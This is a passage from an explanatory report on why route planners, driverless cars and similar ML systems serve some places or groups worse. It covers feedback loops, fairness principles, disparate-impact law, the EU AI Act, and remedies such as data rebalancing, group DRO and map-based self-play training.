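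They also built the test into a planning method and compared it with a standard one over five runs. In an unfair environment, their method greatly reduced the gap in return but earned slightly less reward. In a fair environment where one group started better off, it treated the groups alike once their states became similar, while the standard method kept treating them differently. Real logs would be a harder test, because nobody would know the true causes.

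### Gaps without skewed data

Some gaps appear even without training data. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated fleets of driverless cars in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, using real road networks and taxi records. The audit included a shortest-path planner and two rule-based methods for coordinating vehicles. None of the three learned from past trips, so their gaps could not come from neighbourhoods missing from training data.

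Hu and colleagues divided each trip's time by the time it would take on empty roads. A 2-minute wait makes a 5-minute trip 40% longer but a 20-minute trip only 10% longer, so short trips can look worse even if everybody waits equally long. But long trips pass through more places where traffic can build up. In San Francisco, the shortest-path planner slowed long trips the most relative to their empty-road times, while the two coordinating methods slowed short trips the most.

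To compare neighbourhoods fairly, the researchers sorted trips into ten groups by length and measured how much slower each trip was than its group's average. Large differences between taxi zones remained. They grew with the number of vehicles in all three cities and were larger when the researchers grouped trips by origin rather than destination. Slow zones tended to be next to each other, which would be unlikely if the differences were random.

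This gap isn't all due to the place either. Hu and colleagues report that their method, which reroutes the most delayed vehicles around recent congestion, reduced both the total delay and the differences between zones. The simulation released every trip at the same moment as a stress test, so real delays would probably be smaller.

Differences in how fast travellers learn can also create a gap. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 commuters from two starting points who choose routes by trial and error and add to each other's congestion. On a small road network, the gap between the two groups stayed around zero when both learned at the same speed. When one group learned faster, it got shorter trips and kept that advantage, although the network as a whole was about as efficient as before.

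The researchers then simulated part of the Amsterdam metro. They first calculated what would happen at equilibrium, where no commuter could gain by switching routes while everyone else kept theirs.

| Network | Total travel cost | Extra cost per commuter from the West |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line, which opened in 2018 | 7,349 | 13.8 |
| With a hypothetical West–Amstel line | 6,648 | 4.5 |

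Each new line should make trips shorter and more equal. But with the North–South line, commuters from the West had longer trips than they would at equilibrium if commuters from the East learned faster. With the hypothetical line, some differences in learning speed kept the network from reaching equilibrium. Michailidis and colleagues used learning speed as a stand-in for resources, citing research that people with more money tend to explore more. They set the speeds themselves, so the simulation shows that this kind of gap is possible but doesn't measure its size in Amsterdam.

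Both studies give auditors reason not to attribute all delay beyond the best possible time to the training data, because congestion and travellers' habits can add delay that more data would not remove.

### What does an operator owe?

Measuring the parts of a gap doesn't settle which of them are unfair. Four common principles give different answers in the town.

| Principle | What it asks for | Choice among the three planners |
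|---|---|---|
| Equal results | The same trip time in both districts | Main road for everybody |
| Equal care | The same effort to find good routes in both | Correct factors, if regret is a good sign of effort |
| Priority to the worst off | More weight on gains for people with slower trips | Correct factors |
| A minimum for all | No trip longer than a set limit | With a limit of 7 minutes, either of those two; with a limit of 5, none |

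All of the principles justify correcting the planner's mistake, because replacing the shared factor with correct ones narrows the gap, removes the regret, helps the people with the slowest trips and makes nobody worse off. They lead to different conclusions about whether the remaining 2-minute gap, which comes from the place itself, is unfair.

The route planner's operator didn't build South's streets, which is a good reason to hold it responsible only for regret and to ask the city to deal with the streets. But people don't always choose where they live. Saxena and colleagues point out that landlords often turn away families with housing vouchers, even when the vouchers would let them afford a better neighbourhood. They argue that the law should treat a home postcode as something such families cannot change, much as it treats race. On this view, a disadvantage that comes from the place still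 calls for a remedy, though not necessarily from the operator.

The best-known objection to equal results is the levelling-down objection. Switching everybody from correct factors to the main road makes North and South equal, but it makes people in North 2 minutes worse off and doesn't help people in South. If equality is valuable in itself, this change is an improvement in at least one way. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the objection, noted that it is hard to believe a change could be better in any way if it is better for nobody.

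Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among others, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still clearly wrong overall. Larry Temkin rejects the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody. It seems bad, for example, if wrongdoers end up better off than good people, even if nobody would gain from changing this.

There are also practical replies to the levelling-down objection. Drivers share road space, so holding some back can speed up others, in which case the change isn't levelling down. And barring an operator from launching in North until its service is equally good in South would give it a reason to improve South. People in North would have to wait, so the rule makes sense only if the operator is likely to make that improvement.

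Equal care can also lead to levelling down if an auditor measures it by regret. A planner that sent North down the main road and South down the side street would cause 2 minutes of regret in each district. It would pass a test of equal regret with trips of 6 and 8 minutes, even though each trip could be 2 minutes shorter. Auditors should therefore check that regret is low everywhere, not just equal. But low regret is an imperfect sign of effort, because regret can stay high in a district that is difficult to learn even if the operator works hard there.

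Giving priority to the worst off avoids the objection, because on this view making North slower has no value unless somebody gains. In its strictest form, however, the view would justify any loss in North to save people in South one second. A more plausible version gives South's gains more weight but still counts North's losses. Either version also requires deciding who is worst off. A rich commuter in South may have a slower trip than a poor one in North but a much easier life.

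A minimum for everyone fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that what matters is whether people have enough, not whether they have the same amount. It suits services such as ambulances, where a delay beyond some point causes deaths. Its weaknesses are that somebody has to choose the minimum and that it ignores inequality among people who get at least that much.

### How the principle changes a transport line

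*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Transport Network Design through Reinforcement Learning* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2023) trains policies to design a new transport line in Amsterdam and another in Xi'an. Each policy places one stop at a time on a map of the city. The paper sorts the city's areas into five groups by house price and measures how much of each group's travel demand the line would serve.

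The versions differed only in their reward. One maximized the total demand served. Another, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, maximized the demand served for the group that had the least before the new line. A third used the generalised Gini function, and a fourth subtracted a penalty for differences between groups.

Maximizing the total tended to serve the most demand but distributed service less equally. As expected, policies trained with each fairness reward did better than the baselines on that reward's goal. The trade-off between efficiency and equality differed between the two cities. The more useful result is that the same method produces different lines in the same city depending on the choice of reward, which the data can't determine.

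An invented choice between three lines and two equal-sized groups shows how this happens.

| Line | Poorer group's demand served | Richer group's demand served |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% |
| B | 5% | 7% |
| C | 4% | 4% |

Maximizing the total selects line A. Maximizing the poorer group's share selects line B, as does the generalised Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The penalty version scores each line by adding the two percentages and subtracting λ times their variance, which is 25 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If λ is 1, line B scores highest, with 11. If λ is 5, line C scores highest, with 8 to B's 7, although both groups would be better off with B. A strong penalty for inequality can therefore cause levelling down that nobody intended.

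### What the law requires

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others. If a planner gives a mostly Black district worse routes because it has little data on that district, the legal question would usually be one of disparate impact. Income and postcode are not protected in the same way as race, so a gap between rich and poor districts may fall outside these laws.

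The theory of disparate impact dates from a 1971 Supreme Court case about employment. According to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), the court ruled that a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately affects a protected group and the employer can't show that it relates to job performance. The test resembles the split between place and regret, because an employer can defend a gap by showing a good reason for it.

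In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Department of Justice (2025) removed them from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The change took effect on December 10, 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same, effective June 11, 2026, so its rules now cover only intentional discrimination. The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule from the health department.

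The new rules have a large practical effect on transport. The Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, so people relied on federal agencies to enforce them. If a federally funded bus agency now adopts a planner that unintentionally serves minority districts badly, the Transportation Department will not act on the gap alone. Workers can still bring their own claims against employers, because the new rules don't repeal the employment statute or overturn the 1971 ruling.

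Claims Journal reports that supporters of the change argue disparate-impact liability wrongly presumes discrimination wherever groups have different results. Measuring regret partly addresses that objection, because regret leaves out differences that no policy could have avoided. But it can't show intent, which the federal rules now require.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, are sufficiently representative, and take account of the geographical setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. This is close to a legal duty of coverage, but it doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for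 AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Many route planners will probably fall outside Article 10 even then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system isn't a safety component if its only purpose is convenience, user assistance or efficient service. A planner that saves commuters time fits that description. A system that dispatches ambulances would count as high-risk, because the Act lists emergency dispatch among its sensitive uses. Driverless cars come under separate EU vehicle regulations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists these among the laws that the Act amends, so Article 10 affects driverless cars only through future vehicle rules.

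Meeting a data requirement doesn't guarantee good service, either. If 5% of the town's trips are in South, a log with 5% of its trips from South is representative, but people there still lose 2 minutes because of the shared factor. Checking whether such a loss falls on a particular ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The 2026 amendment lets developers and users of any AI system process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. Operators of ordinary route planners may therefore run this check, but the amendment doesn't require them to.

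## Does the gap grow after deployment?

The gap can grow after deployment because a deployed policy influences the data its successor learns from. For example, a route planner sends people down certain roads, their phones record those roads, and engineers train the next version on the records. Mathematical models and simulations show how this loop can widen or close a gap between groups, but there is very little evidence from real roads.

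A deployed policy is more likely to correct a mistake when it overestimates an option than when it underestimates one. If a planner with separate factors for each district wrongly expects South's side street to be fast, it sends people there, and data from their slow trips corrects the estimate. If it wrongly expects a fast street to be slow, it sends few people there, and the mistake can last.

The cautious planner from earlier made the second mistake in South, where 15 more side-street trips would have changed its advice. But if everybody follows that advice, only the main road gains trips. The main road's time, including the safety margin, falls from 6.18 minutes towards 6.00, while the side street's stays at 6.39. Changing the advice would then take 45 more side-street trips instead of 15.

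### Police patrols and the urn model

The best-known model of this loop is about policing. Predictive policing systems use crime records to direct patrols, and the patrols then add to the records. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if Oakland used PredPol, a system the Los Angeles police were using. PredPol models crimes like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same area.

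Lum and Isaac ran PredPol on Oakland's past records and used an artificial population based on public health data to simulate drug crime. When they added the incidents that patrols discovered to the records, the predictions moved far from the true rates in the simulation, and police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this result with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

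Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and crime is equally common in both districts. If the officer's first discovery is in A, the urn has two red balls and one black, and the chance of patrolling A rises to 67%. Another discovery in A raises it to 75%. Nothing pulls the chance back towards 50%, because the officer can't record crimes in a district nobody is patrolling.

In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The table shows the results when crime rates are equal.

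| Starting balls (A, B) | Average long-run share for A | Range for 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 10, 10 | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| 609, 379 | 62% | 59% to 65% |

If each district starts with one ball, there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. The last row uses past incident counts from the two Oakland districts with the most incidents. With so many records, chance matters much less, but the urn keeps its initial imbalance. An officer who picked a district at random each day would eventually learn that the rates were equal.

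If the rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B has 52% of the crime but ends up with 100% of the patrols. However, this could take far longer than any real system would run. If both districts start with the same large number of balls, B's number must grow to about 31 billion times its starting value before B gets 90% of the patrols. With rates of 10% and 20%, it must grow to only 81 times its starting value.

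Patrols concentrate faster if the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in Oakland, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. When they paired the busiest district with the second busiest, the busiest ended up with all the patrols, although it had only 57% of the pair's estimated drug incidents. The past records were also a poor guide to drug use. The busiest district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as a randomly chosen one, but only 1.6 times the estimated drug use.

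Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because residents can report crimes whether or not police are patrolling nearby. If these reports count as much as crimes that police discover, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives the busiest district about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%. This assumes that reports from every district reflect its true crime rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

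One proposed way to correct the feedback loop is to discard more records from the districts that police visit most. Suppose police spend 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, and discover a crime on 10% of days in each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 from each, which correctly shows equal rates. Giving less weight to records from districts that police visit more often has the same effect without discarding data. Neither method works for a district that police never visit.

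Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol over 300 simulated years. With it, the predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio but were still noisy.

How far this applies to a route planner depends on what it learns from. The number of trips does not bias a planner that averages trip times, since 500 eight-minute trips have the same average as 20 eight-minute trips. The risk is greater for a planner that learns from which roads people choose. If many of the drivers in Google's data were following the app's suggestions, training could treat the app's earlier advice as the drivers' own preference and reinforce it.

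### When badly served users leave

People who get bad routes may stop using the planner, and their trips then disappear from its training data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this in rounds. A group with λ users in one round has

λ × ν(R) + b

users in the next, where R is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the system serves it. ν(R) is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b is the number of new users.

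Small differences in the share of users who stay can have large effects. A district that gains 100 new users a month and keeps 90% of its existing ones settles at 1,000 users. If it keeps only 80%, it settles at 500.

Retraining can widen the gap if one model has to compromise between groups. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the model outputs one number for two groups whose ideal numbers are −1 and +1. Each group's loss is the squared distance between its ideal number and the model's output. If the groups are the same size, the model outputs 0 and both groups have a loss of 1.

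Now suppose the +1 group grows to 51% of users. The model moves to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to 0.96 and raises the other's to 1.04. If the share of users who stay is e^(−R), the +1 group keeps 38.3% of its users and the other group keeps 35.3%. The +1 group's share rises to 51.1% in the next round and keeps growing until almost all users belong to it.

For k groups with equal sizes and equal losses, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable in a standard class of problems if

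S > k(1 − ν) / |ν′|.

S measures how strongly the groups' losses respond to a change in the mix of users, and |ν′| measures how quickly the share of users who stay falls as losses rise. In the example, S is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so any small imbalance grows. A group that falls slightly behind will keep shrinking if the model favours larger groups strongly enough and people are quick to leave. If people stay whatever their losses because they have no alternative, the balance is stable.

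A planner with a separate factor for each district avoids this competition, because more trips in North don't change the estimates for South. But the analysis assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the random error that grows as a group's number of records shrinks. South could still get worse routes as fewer people there use the planner.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system with 1,000 participants, who copied tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English and then said whether they would keep using the system. With ordinary training, about 70% of those copying African-American English said they would. The researchers calculated the later rounds from these answers, so they didn't observe anybody leaving over time.

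A fairness rule meant to retain users has to address their reasons for leaving. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that if people leave because of high losses, equalizing the losses keeps each group's size in proportion to the number of new users it attracts. Equalizing something else can make one group shrink. People may also respond to how others fare. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates loan applicants who can give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happened to their peers.

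### Fairness rules that do harm later

A rule that makes today's decisions more equal can leave the group it is meant to protect worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows this for bank loans. In its simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

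In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects a profit only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. A bank that maximizes profit will therefore not lend to people whose scores the loan would probably lower, but a bank that has to lend to both groups at the same rate might lend to them.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, and the bank lends to the most reliable 30, then to 30 more, then to another 30.

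| Loans to the group | Repayment chance of the last 30 borrowers | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | +15.75 |
| 60 | 60% | +11.25 |
| 90 | 40% | −6.75 |

If a profit-maximizing bank would make 30 loans to a group, a rule that raised the number to 60 would cause what Liu and colleagues call "relative harm", because the group's score would rise less than it would with 30 loans. Raising the number to 90 would cause "active harm", because the score would fall.

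They then used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to compare Black and White borrowers. Lending to both groups at equal rates lowered the Black group's average score, while the equal opportunity rule did not. But when a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, neither rule lowered it.

Liu and colleagues also show that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. This matters here because a cautious system will often underestimate places and people it has little data on. In their model, a refusal doesn't lower the applicant's score, so the model may understate the benefits of lending more.

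Their analysis covers one round of decisions. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated the same lending problem over many rounds in *Fairness is not static*. The bank that followed equal opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores widened (SwissCognitive, *Googles new ML fairness gym has a clear mission*, 2020). The rule also missed its own goal over the whole period. Srinivasan explains in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020) that equal rates in each round did not produce equal rates overall, the same paradox as in the two-step ride-request example.

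Longer simulations aren't necessarily more realistic. Gohar and colleagues note that researchers sometimes study a single step because other influences may dominate over longer periods. The results also depend on how people respond to a decision. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes another 2020 study in which being accepted could either give people a "leg-up" or reduce their motivation to improve. The same rule could narrow a gap in one case and widen it in the other.

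A driverless taxi service could face a similar problem. If a rule required it to accept the same share of requests in every district, it might send cars onto streets where they drive badly, and passengers could stop using the service because of the failures. No known study has tested this.

### When fairness pays for itself

Over many steps, fairness can also cost much less than it seems to at first. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define its price as

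price of fairness = 1 − (best result with the fairness limit) / (best result without it),

taking the worst case over all possible populations. A result here is the decision-maker's total gain, such as a bank's profit. The fairness limit caps the difference between the two groups' average scores after the decisions.

In a single step, the price can be close to 1, where the decision-maker gives up nearly everything, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many steps, Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be close to zero with a simple "investment" policy. It selects everybody whose score is likely to rise, even if the decision-maker expects to lose money on some of them at first. In the lending example with the 80% threshold, the loss-making borrowers are those with a repayment chance between 67% and 80%. As they repay, their scores rise and they become profitable, so the early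 losses end and the profits continue.

The proofs make the strong assumptions that scores have a maximum and that the policy never selects people who are likely to lose both their own points and the decision-maker's money. The fairness limit must therefore be loose enough to allow for the gap that these people leave. One version of the proof also requires failures to be rare among everyone else.

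In a simulation with a million artificial people and 100 steps, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit. Jabbari and Wang used real credit scores only in their single-step tests. Better simulations would help. *MAFE* (2025) describes a lack of realistic environments for this kind of research and introduces a set of simulations for systems with several decision-makers.

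### What works against the loops

Opening in a poorly covered district can improve later trips, because the early ones provide data. Developers also improve coverage by recording human driving before a launch. But companies tend to expand where they expect customers. Flynn and colleagues give the example of electric car chargers, which companies build where demand is already high. People in places without chargers then have less reason to buy electric cars, which keeps demand there low. Flynn and colleagues argue that this widens the divide between regions, but they don't measure the effect.

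A policy can also explore by sometimes choosing an option whose outcome is uncertain. Lee and colleagues simulated lenders that were more willing to grant a loan when their predictions were uncertain. This improved measures of fairness without reducing the lender's overall benefit. They warn that random decisions can treat similar people differently, which may be illegal in areas such as lending and employment. Exploration is easier to justify for a route planner, where a bad choice usually delays the trip by a few minutes, than for a driverless car, where it could injure somebody.

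People who ignore the planner's advice also provide this kind of evidence. If 4% of travellers in South took the side street against the cautious planner's advice, the planner would have enough side-street trips to correct its mistake after about 520 more trips in the district. The drivers who used the gated road in Nottingham corrected Google's map in this way. Such corrections come soonest where a planner has many users, so they may help least in the districts with the least data, a weakness similar to Street Bump's.

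### Evidence from real roads

No known study has followed a gap between districts through successive versions of a deployed route planner or driving system. Parts of the data-collection loop exist in practice, since Google learns from its users' trips and Waymo has no driverless trips outside its service areas. Neither fact shows that later versions got worse, or improved more slowly, in places with few records. The road in Nottingham is a single documented case in which use corrected a deployed planner's mistake.

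The evidence that badly served users leave and stop supplying data comes from simulations and the autocomplete test. The evidence that fairness rules can cause delayed harm comes from models of lending. Neither effect has been documented in routing or driving.

Operators could look for these effects by recording the number of trips, the avoidable delay and the share of users who came back for each district and each new version. A fall in South's trips after its routes got worse would suggest that users were leaving because of the planner, especially if trips in similar districts with unchanged routes held steady.

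## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

When a performance gap comes from having too little data from some places, collecting more there is the most dependable remedy, but it helps only if the model can learn from it. Developers who can't get more data can change how they train on what they have, train the policy in a simulator, or avoid using it in places its training data doesn't cover well. These remedies can also have drawbacks, sometimes for people in the underrepresented places.

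### How much does more data help?

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error as

error = σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ,

where the group supplies n_g of the n training records. The first term falls only as the group's own records increase. The second falls as anybody's records increase, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The constants differ between groups. If each group has its own model, τ is zero, because other people's records can't help. If everybody follows the same rule and the model treats them alike, σ is zero, and it doesn't matter whose records they are.

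Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training models on many mixtures of groups. Two of the datasets gave nearly opposite results. In one, a model predicts whether the subject of a picture travels by air or by land, and the groups are animals and vehicles. In the other, a model predicts a reader's star rating from a book review, and the groups are history and fantasy. The table applies the fitted formulas to a group that supplies a tenth of the data (1,000 of 10,000 pictures or 5,000 of 50,000 reviews).

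| Training data | Animal pictures: share wrong | History reviews: average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14.2% | 0.538 |
| Twice as many records from the group, same total | 10.3% | 0.537 |
| Twice the total, same number from the group | 14.2% | 0.512 |

Performance on animal images improves only with more animal images in the training data, but performance on history reviews improves more from adding fantasy reviews than from adding history reviews. The exact values of the fitted constants are not very reliable, because Rolf and colleagues found that a range of constants fitted the same results.

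The formula also shows how to divide a fixed data budget. If p is the same for every group, the average error is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. Suppose 5% of the town's travellers are in South, both districts have the same σ, and p is 1. South's best share of the log is then √0.05 / (√0.05 + √0.95), or 19%. Even an operator that cares only about the average error should collect far more than 5% of its trips in South, because each extra trip reduces the error less in a district that already has thousands.

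This advice depends on the model being able to learn something specific to South. With 19% of the side-street trips, the single slowness factor would rise from 1.05 to 1.19. The planner would predict 4.7 minutes for the side street and still send everybody down it.

Shifting data towards a neglected group may do little harm to other people. In the experiments, average error hardly changed across a wide range of mixtures, while the errors of individual groups changed a lot. In a planning test, Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then chose the mixture with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. Over ten trials, this gave a lower worst-group error than equal or proportional shares without raising the average error. But a pilot of that size is too small to set a quota, because the recommended share for one genre in a new set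 of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

### When rebalancing does almost nothing

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether a group's share of the data matters. They took models already trained to classify chest X-rays, skin images or online comments. For each way of splitting the data into two subgroups, they retrained the model's last layer on 11 mixtures of the same total size, with one subgroup's share ranging from 0 to 100%.

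The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its retraining data contained only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data excluded them. The usual explanations did not account for this difference, because subgroups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the model initially performed poorly, did not consistently gain more from a larger share of the retraining data.

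A better predictor was how differently the model represents the subgroups. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. If X-rays of younger and older patients with the same diagnosis have similar representations, what the model learns from one age group also applies to the other. Alloula and colleagues measure this difference between subgroups by total variation distance, which is 0 if their representations have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

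They prove that if this distance is at most ε and only the last layer changes, then

change in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

When ε was 0.02 and overall accuracy changed by 1 percentage point, no new mixture could change a subgroup's accuracy by more than 5 points. In the experiments, separation also predicted sensitivity when the researchers retrained the whole network, and the effects were larger.

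The most practical test used two large radiology models. Images were most separated by procedure and camera view, and less so by gender and race. As the theory predicts, balancing the data by procedure or view raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer could measure separation before paying to collect data. For driving, this might favour collecting data in a city where people drive on the other side of the road over collecting it in another suburb of the same city. But the study covers only yes-or-no classification, and it swapped records between groups without testing the effect of adding new ones.

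Low separation can also be falsely reassuring. In the town, the map lists the same times for both side streets, so a planner that relies on the map represents them identically even though they need different advice. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares examples with the same correct answer, and the side streets have different ones. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their results to avoid investing in data on marginalized groups.

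### Training for the worst-off group

Developers who can't add to a log can give its scarce records more weight. Importance weighting multiplies each record's loss by its group's share of users divided by the group's share of the log. If South had half of the town's travellers but only 5% of the log's records, each South record would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and each North record a weight of about 0.5. This corrects the proportions but makes the learned policy depend heavily on a few South trips.

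Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, focuses on whichever group is doing worst. It looks for the model f that achieves

min over f of [max over groups g of (average training loss of f on g)].

Changing the objective can't help a model that can't distinguish between the districts. Suppose the town's planner has one slowness factor, c, for both districts. Its squared error is (c − 1)² in North and (c − 2)² in South, and setting c to 1.5 minimizes the larger of the two. The planner then predicts 6 minutes for the side street, the same as for the main road. Whichever way it breaks the tie, one district gets the wrong road.

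Group DRO has a different problem with very flexible models. A large neural network can fit every record in its training data almost perfectly, including the random errors. The average training loss is then close to zero for every group, so the maximum is too, and group DRO has nothing left to improve. The model may still do badly on new trips in South if it has memorized 20 old ones without learning a general pattern, but the objective doesn't measure this because it contains only training losses. The driving model DiffusionDrive likewise failed far more often on new scenes than on its training scenes.

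The usual response is regularization, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalizing complexity or ending training early. Rolf and colleagues used a version of group DRO that varies the strength of regularization by group. Developers can also choose the model with the best worst-group result on new data, but this requires extra records from the group with the fewest.

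Group DRO with regularization worked fairly well on the two image datasets. It reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did, and it sometimes lowered the average error when one group was very scarce. Importance weighting had little effect on two of the other datasets and worsened predictions of book ratings. Both methods helped most when one group had very few records, but a well-balanced training set helped more than either method.

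Both also require a group label for each record. Hashimoto and colleagues, who modelled users leaving a service, proposed a related method that protects any sufficiently large group without such labels.

### One shared model or one for each region?

Giving each region its own model removes the compromise between them. In the simulated merging tests described earlier, the strongest policy had a separate part for each region. A single policy trained on both regions earned 91% as much reward and sometimes crashed. Deng and colleagues also tested a policy trained only in Region 2, which earned 90% as much across both regions without crashing, so adding Region 1 data gained almost no reward and came with crashes. The Region 2 policy probably avoided crashes because cars cut in more often there, so it learned to drive carefully everywhere.

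Separate parts make the system larger, and each region in these tests added 9.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Deng and colleagues designed an alternative that stays the same size. It has one general planner and stores a summary in the map of how people drive on each stretch of road. When the car reaches a stretch, the planner combines its summary with information about nearby vehicles. During training, the planner receives the summaries in only half of the episodes, so it can also drive without them. This planner earned 99% of the strongest policy's reward and had no collisions.

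The results come from two simple road layouts in a simulator, with 100 runs in each. There were no collisions in the 200 runs, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1.5%. The method also needs records of local driving, and on a road without them the car has only the general planner.

A region with few records faces the trade-off from the two-district town, where a separate estimate is less biased but less steady. A common compromise is to treat the shared estimate as if it came from k extra local trips:

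South's factor = (n × South's own average + k × shared factor) / (n + k).

South has n = 20 side-street trips with an average factor of 2, and the shared factor is 1.05. If k is 10, the combined factor is 1.68 and the predicted time is 6.7 minutes, so South's drivers are correctly advised to take the main road. If k is 50, the factor is 1.32 and the prediction is 5.3 minutes, so the advice is still wrong. Strong blending protects a small district from random errors, but it can also hide a real difference until many people have made slow trips. Google's corrections for individual road links work in a similar way.

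### Learning a new city from its map

Wang and colleagues, who measured the drop in performance between Boston and Singapore, also developed a way to reduce it without recording anyone's driving in the new city. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that copies drivers in the first city.

1. Engineers build a simulator from the new city's lane-level map, its speed limits and its typical traffic density. A simple program places cars on the map and gives each one a destination.
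2. Copies of the policy drive all the cars, an arrangement known as self-play. Each car gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more points, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The cars then drive again.

The objective in the third step is

expected reward − λ × D(π₀, π),

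where π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one, and λ is 0.08. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. If the original policy makes one move 90% of the time and another 10%, then D is 0.37 for a policy that splits them evenly and 1.76 for one that reverses them. The penalty keeps habits from real human driving unless the new streets give a good reason to change them.

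NOMAD raised the success rate in Singapore from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version of the policy the researchers tested. Most of the improvement came from the policy staying on the road more often.

| Failures in Singapore | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Hit another vehicle, with or without leaving the road | 3.9% | 0.7% |
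| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% |

(The first two rows both include cars that left the road and had a collision.)

The driving also became more like that of people in Singapore. NOMAD raised the realism score, which compares features such as speed and distance from other cars, from 0.68 to about 0.76. Copying 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore gave 0.70, and recorded human driving scored 0.81. In the other direction, from Singapore to Boston, NOMAD cut the failure rate from 63.3% to 13.6%.

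Self-play on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore than self-play on Singapore's own streets, so the gain depends on the new city's map and not just on more practice. Cars trained by self-play in Singapore without the original policy reached their destinations almost every time, but they drove less like people. A policy that had both the 3,200 local scenarios and self-play did only slightly better than NOMAD. For a policy of this kind, a map and a simulator can therefore provide most of the value of a small set of local recordings. The computing requirement was modest, at 72 hours on an advanced graphics processor.

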